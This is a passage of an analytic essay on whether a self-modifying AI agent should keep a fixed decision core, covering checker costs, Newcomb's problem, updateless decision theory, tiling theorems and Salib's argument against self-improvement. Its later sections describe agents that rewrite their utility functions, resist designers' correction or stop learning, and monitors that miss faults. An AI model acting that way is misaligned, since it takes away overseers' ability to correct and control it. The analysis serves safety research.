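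Hutter concedes that the constants are tremendous. He points out that the proof search does not depend on the input, so an agent with many questions of the same kind needs to run it only once. But no agent will complete 10³⁰⁰ steps even once. His suggestion of using a better theorem prover is more promising.

A Gödel machine is still subject to these constants at the start, because it must find its first useful proof with its original searcher. It can rewrite that searcher, but this helps only if some improvement has a proof the machine can find early.

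Schmidhuber's objection also applies much more to a fixed searcher than to a fixed core. Designers could fix only the proof checker and let the agent replace the searcher freely, much as Amin's gate accepts proofs from a language model.

Hutter acknowledges that none of this helps with problems that nobody can specify exactly. A fixed core therefore has to judge the candidate in the running example by its results and keep monitoring it.

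### What it costs to keep a checker

Watching the candidate takes resources too. In the earlier calculation, the agent expected the candidate to gain about 92 right answers over 1,000 questions, but with a 1% chance of a hidden fault that would lose 5,000. The expected loss from the fault was 50, so replacing the incumbent was worth about 42 right answers.

Suppose the agent instead keeps the incumbent as a checker, at 0.02 per question, or 20 in total. If the checks avert a fraction f of the expected loss, this arrangement is worth

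92 − 20 − 50(1 − f) = 22 + 50f.

Using a checker beats replacing the core if f, the fraction of the expected loss that the checker averts, is more than 0.4. The total is 47 if the checker averts half of the loss and 32 if it averts a fifth.

Whether the checker is worth keeping depends heavily on the length of the series. Over 10,000 questions, the checker would use up 200. If the chance and size of the fault stayed the same, even a perfect checker would not be worth keeping for the whole series.

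The agent could check only some of the questions. Suppose the fault always produces 20 visibly odd answers before it does any damage. A checker that looks at a random tenth of the questions has about an 88% chance of seeing at least one odd answer, and uses up only 2 per 1,000 questions. But if the fault gives no warning, checking a tenth of the questions averts only a tenth as much of the loss as checking them all.

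It is also unclear whether this incumbent could avert 40% of the loss. If the two procedures make independent mistakes, they disagree on 26% of questions even when the candidate is working well, so a single disagreement is no cause for alarm. The incumbent would detect that the candidate had started guessing, because disagreements would rise to about 50%, but it would probably miss a single disastrous answer. A simpler check, such as whether the candidate has tried to write to the core's memory, may avert more of the loss and take less time.

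### When the core itself is at fault

A checker under the core's control cannot correct a fault in how the core makes decisions. Causal decision theory, which recommends the act with the best expected effects, may have such a fault. Newcomb's problem is the usual example. A reliable predictor has put $1,000 in an open box. It has also put $1 million in a closed box, but only if it predicted that the agent would take just the closed box. An agent that follows causal decision theory takes both boxes, because its choice can no longer change what is in them. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, agents that take both boxes average $11,000, while agents that take only the closed box average $990,000.

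Suppose the agent can rewrite itself the day before the predictor examines it. The rewrite would affect the prediction, so by causal decision theory's own standard, the agent should become one that takes only the closed box. In *Understanding Trust* (March 2025), Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport regard a decision theory that recommends its own replacement as in some sense inconsistent. Defenders of causal decision theory often reply that Newcomb's problem rewards irrational agents. Even so, an agent that must keep a causal core would give up about $979,000 on average, and by its own standard would wish it could change.

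Rewriting would not remove the whole fault, however. If the predictor examined the agent before the rewrite, nothing the agent does now can affect the prediction, so a causal core would have no reason to give up the extra $1,000. It would build a successor that takes one box if the predictor examined the agent after the rewrite, and both boxes if the predictor examined it before. The successor might have no reason to change this rule, so part of the original fault could last forever. Designers who know about the fault would do better to correct it before they switch the agent on.

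### Updateless decision theory

Updateless decision theory is meant to give an agent no reason to replace itself. Wei Dai introduced the idea in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). The agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would face.

Dai describes the agent as an algorithm, S, that receives all its memories and observations and returns a decision. The world is also a program, and it may run S in several places. S chooses the output with the best consequences across all of them. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor works out what S will do, so S's output determines both the prediction and the choice. S therefore takes only the closed box.

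The theory's stranger consequences appear in a case called counterfactual mugging. Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that has just seen heads can only lose by paying, so causal decision theory recommends refusing. Before the toss, however, the policy of paying was worth

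0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 100 = $45,

and refusing was worth nothing. An updateless agent pays. It does not need to bind itself in advance, since it already acts as it would have wanted to bind itself.

The theory has two main versions. Let o be an observation, including everything the agent remembers, let π\* be the agent's policy, and let u be utility. UDT 1.0 chooses one action at a time:

π\*(o) = the action a with the highest E[ u | π\*(o) = a ].

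UDT 1.1 chooses its response to every possible observation at once:

π\* = the policy π with the highest E[ u | π\* = π ].

In both versions, the expected value E uses the agent's original prior, without updating it on o.

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport show the difference between UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1 with two buttons. An agent presses red or green, loses its memory of the choice, and then chooses again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets $10 if it pressed green both times, $5 if it pressed red both times, and otherwise nothing. UDT 1.1 chooses green both times. Under UDT 1.0, an agent that assigns probability q to having pressed red the first time expects $10(1 − q) from green and $5q from red, so it presses red if q is more than 2/3. Such an agent could gain by rewriting itself to follow UDT 1.1.

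### Three tiling theorems

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport then ask when an updateless agent would choose not to modify itself. In their model, a self-modifying action forces the agent to respond in a particular way to particular observations. Each such action has a look-alike that leaves the agent unchanged. For example, a robot might change its circuits with a soldering iron, or only pretend to, and no outside observer could tell the difference.

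Any such theorem has to assume that the environment is fair, because an unfair one could penalize agents for leaving themselves unchanged. Policy Fairness assumes that two policies have the same expected utility if they lead to the same outward behaviour. A fair environment may penalize an agent for walking east, since it can walk another way, but not for being written in C++.

Given Policy Fairness, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy (Theorem 1). For every self-modifying policy, another policy produces the same behaviour without self-modification, and by Policy Fairness the two are equally good. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport find this unsatisfying because the agent settles everything in a single calculation, so it never has to trust a later decision. The theorem therefore does not satisfy the Vingean principle.

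Theorem 2 shows that UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action, given an assumption called Policy Coordination. Under this assumption, if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, then each of that policy's actions, considered alone, must also look at least as good as the agent's own action. The two-button case violates the assumption, because green is better as a policy but can look worse as a single choice. The agent therefore trusts itself only because the assumption excludes the cases where that trust would be mistaken, and we learn little about how its way of deciding could justify the trust.

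Theorem 3 replaces this assumption with more detailed ones. A self-modifying action may now force only one response to another observation, and that response may not be a further self-modification. For an action that forces a later choice, the proof goes roughly as follows:

1. Forcing the later choice is worth the same as the harmless look-alike would be if the later self were going to make that choice anyway. This is Fine-Grained Fairness.
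2. That value is no higher than the value of the best combination of a harmless present action and a later choice.
3. Suppose the agent knows only that its later self will make whichever choice belongs to the best combination. With a suitable present action, it expects at least as much utility as if it knew which choice that was. This is Faith in Joint Argmax.
4. The agent is certain that the later choice that looks best on its own also belongs to the best combination. This is Action Coordination.
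5. The agent is certain that its later self will make the choice that looks best on its own. This is Knowledge of Decision Procedure. Leaving the later self free is therefore at least as good as forcing its choice.

This is closer to the trust that the Vingean principle requires, because the agent reasons about how its later self will decide without knowing what it will decide. But step 3 relies on a strong assumption, that the agent either knows how good its later choice will be or overestimates it. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is, and call the assumption "almost a violation of the Vingean Principle".

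Suppose an agent values move A at 0.70 and move B at 0.60, but thinks there is a 10% chance that its later calculation will pick B by mistake. It then values its later choice at 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.69, so it would rather force move A now. This kind of doubt is one of the main reasons an agent might want to control its later self, and Faith in Joint Argmax rules it out. The theorem therefore comes close to assuming the trust it is meant to establish.

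An updateless agent also relies on its original prior, which is a problem because a limited reasoner's early beliefs can be almost arbitrary. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport want the agent to act as if it had updated whenever that is an advantage. In their version of counterfactual mugging, the coin is biased and the agent first sees some practice tosses. If Omega predicts what the agent would do after seeing those particular tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the chance of heads, and pay only if the estimate is below 10/11. If Omega instead averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the ones it saw and pay. They conjecture that logical induction with some extra conditions could support such reasoning and lead to a more realistic theorem, but they have not proved this.

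### Permanent changes

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport expect the most realistic theorems to keep some limits on self-modification, especially for agents that learn. An agent cannot learn how good a permanent change is, because at any finite time it has seen only part of the consequences. They count a change as permanent if it alters infinitely many of the agent's responses, directly or through an endless chain of further changes.

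The same difficulty appears in a milder form in practice. If the agent in the running example uses the candidate for 100 questions and then returns to the incumbent, it can use the result to decide what to do next. If it overwrites the incumbent, the trial never ends and the agent can no longer compare the two. An agent with a fixed core can replace a permanent change with a series of temporary ones by deciding after every 100 questions whether to continue.

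This seems to be the best argument for keeping the ability to return to the old core, but it has limits. An agent that will answer only 1,000 questions never makes a permanent change in the strict sense, and it might learn from other agents that have already made the same replacement.

### When an agent would rewrite itself safely

A core stays fixed only if nothing changes it. Everitt and colleagues think it would be hard to stop a highly intelligent agent from finding ways to modify itself. A robot might plug itself into a computer terminal and alter its own code, or a Mars rover might damage its computer by running into a rock. They therefore prefer to design agents that have no wish to make harmful changes, and compare three ways in which an agent might value its future:

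| Agent | Utility function it uses to judge the future | Policy it expects to follow | Attitude to self-modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Present or future | Wants to change its goal |
| Ignorant | Its present one | Its present one | Indifferent |
| Realistic | Its present one | The one it will really have | Avoids harmful changes |

Suppose an agent plays chess through a text interface, and a bug lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Without the change, it expects a utility of 0.6 per step. With the change, it would stop trying to win and average 0.1 per step by its original function. If each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, a steady utility of x per step adds up to 10x. The hedonistic agent uses the new function to value the future after the change, so it compares 10 with 6 and makes the change. The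 realistic agent keeps using the original function, which gives 1 with the change and 6 without, so it leaves its utility function alone. The ignorant agent also uses the original function but assumes it will go on playing as before, so it expects 6 either way and might make the change by accident.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally in the situations that arise. The agent may still rewrite itself, for example to save computing time. They call the good performance of realistic agents "nearly tautological", because the definition already measures the future by the agent's original goal. Starting with an optimal policy and knowing what each modification will do are the difficult parts, and an agent considering a smarter core can usually do neither. Judging the change by its original goal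 is still sensible, but the theorem doesn't help it estimate what the change will do.

Realistic agents can also be too attached to their present goals. If the designers specified the utility function wrongly, the agent will resist correction. If they meant the function to change as the agent learned what people value, the agent may rewrite itself to stop learning. It may also stop exploring unfamiliar options if exploring lowers its expected utility. Designers may therefore want a core that only they can change.

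### Why a capable agent might decline to improve itself

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the law professor Peter Salib (2024) argues that an AI system able to improve itself might choose not to, for the same reason that people fear more capable AI. The improved version, he says, might have different goals and be too capable for the original to stop.

Copying the original's programmed goal would not solve this, because a system may not value exactly what its training rewarded. Salib imagines an AI that is rewarded in training for making paper clips and comes to value bending metal into the right shape. It trains a more capable successor with the same rewards, but the successor discovers that casting clips is more efficient and comes to value casting. The successor makes more paper clips, but from the original's point of view it is a failure. Salib also cites a real system that learned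 to open chests with keys. When there were later twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, though half were useless.

Even an exact copy of an agent can be its rival. If the original wants to maximise the metal that it bends itself, the copy will want to maximise the metal that the copy bends, and the two will compete for the same metal.

Salib argues that whether a system improves itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: to improve itself, to recognise the risk, and to align the improved version with its own goals. He expects it to recognise the risk first and to solve alignment last. It would then stop at roughly human level until it had solved alignment, though people might still push ahead without its help. If alignment came before self-improvement, the system could improve itself at once. But Salib thinks that order is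 likely only if alignment is fairly easy, in which case people would probably solve it soon too.

Salib's argument is strongest against retraining a whole system, which may change its goals along with its abilities. It is much weaker against running new procedures under a fixed core, since an agent can use a faster sorting routine without adopting any new goal. Salib also considers faster hardware a relatively low-risk improvement. So his argument gives an agent a reason to prefer limited changes, but not to avoid all improvement.

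Even an agent that recognises a risk may have reason to take it. Suppose an improved version would gain 100 if it kept the original's goals and lose 1,000 if it did not. By expected utility, the original should go ahead if the chance of different goals is below 1/11, or about 9%. Salib's evidence about language models comes from GPT-4, which could explain the danger but was not yet good at machine learning research, so it does not show that a more capable system would act on the explanation. The Darwin Gödel Machine does not show this either, because its agents rewrote their code as part of the experiment. Researchers could test whether capable agents would act on the danger by offering them a choice between retraining and new tools that bring the same gain, and varying the stated chance that retraining would change their goals.

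### What would favour each side

How much an agent could speed up by rewriting its core depends on the share of its time the core uses. If the core takes up 1% of the time, even an infinitely fast replacement would save only that 1%. If it takes up 90%, a better core could make the agent up to ten times as fast. Designers can measure this share before deciding whether to risk replacing the core.

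The case for rewriting would also be stronger if agents could find and correct real faults in their own cores. The self-modifying systems described earlier provide little evidence about this, because most change the programs that do the tasks and leave the rule for accepting changes alone. A fairer experiment would compare agents that may rewrite this rule with agents that may not, give both groups the same computing time, and score them on new tasks with a test that neither can alter. If the agents that may rewrite the rule did better over many runs and rarely lost the ability to recognise their mistakes, that would strongly favour rewriting.

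A fixed core is more attractive when a fault could do serious damage, warning signs appear early, and checks require few resources. It is less attractive when the designers have good reason to doubt the core's standard, because any fault in that standard will also affect its checks. They can reduce this danger by keeping only a small program fixed, which stores the old version and restores it when the new one fails a test. The agent could then rewrite nearly everything else, but it would still depend on someone having chosen the right test.
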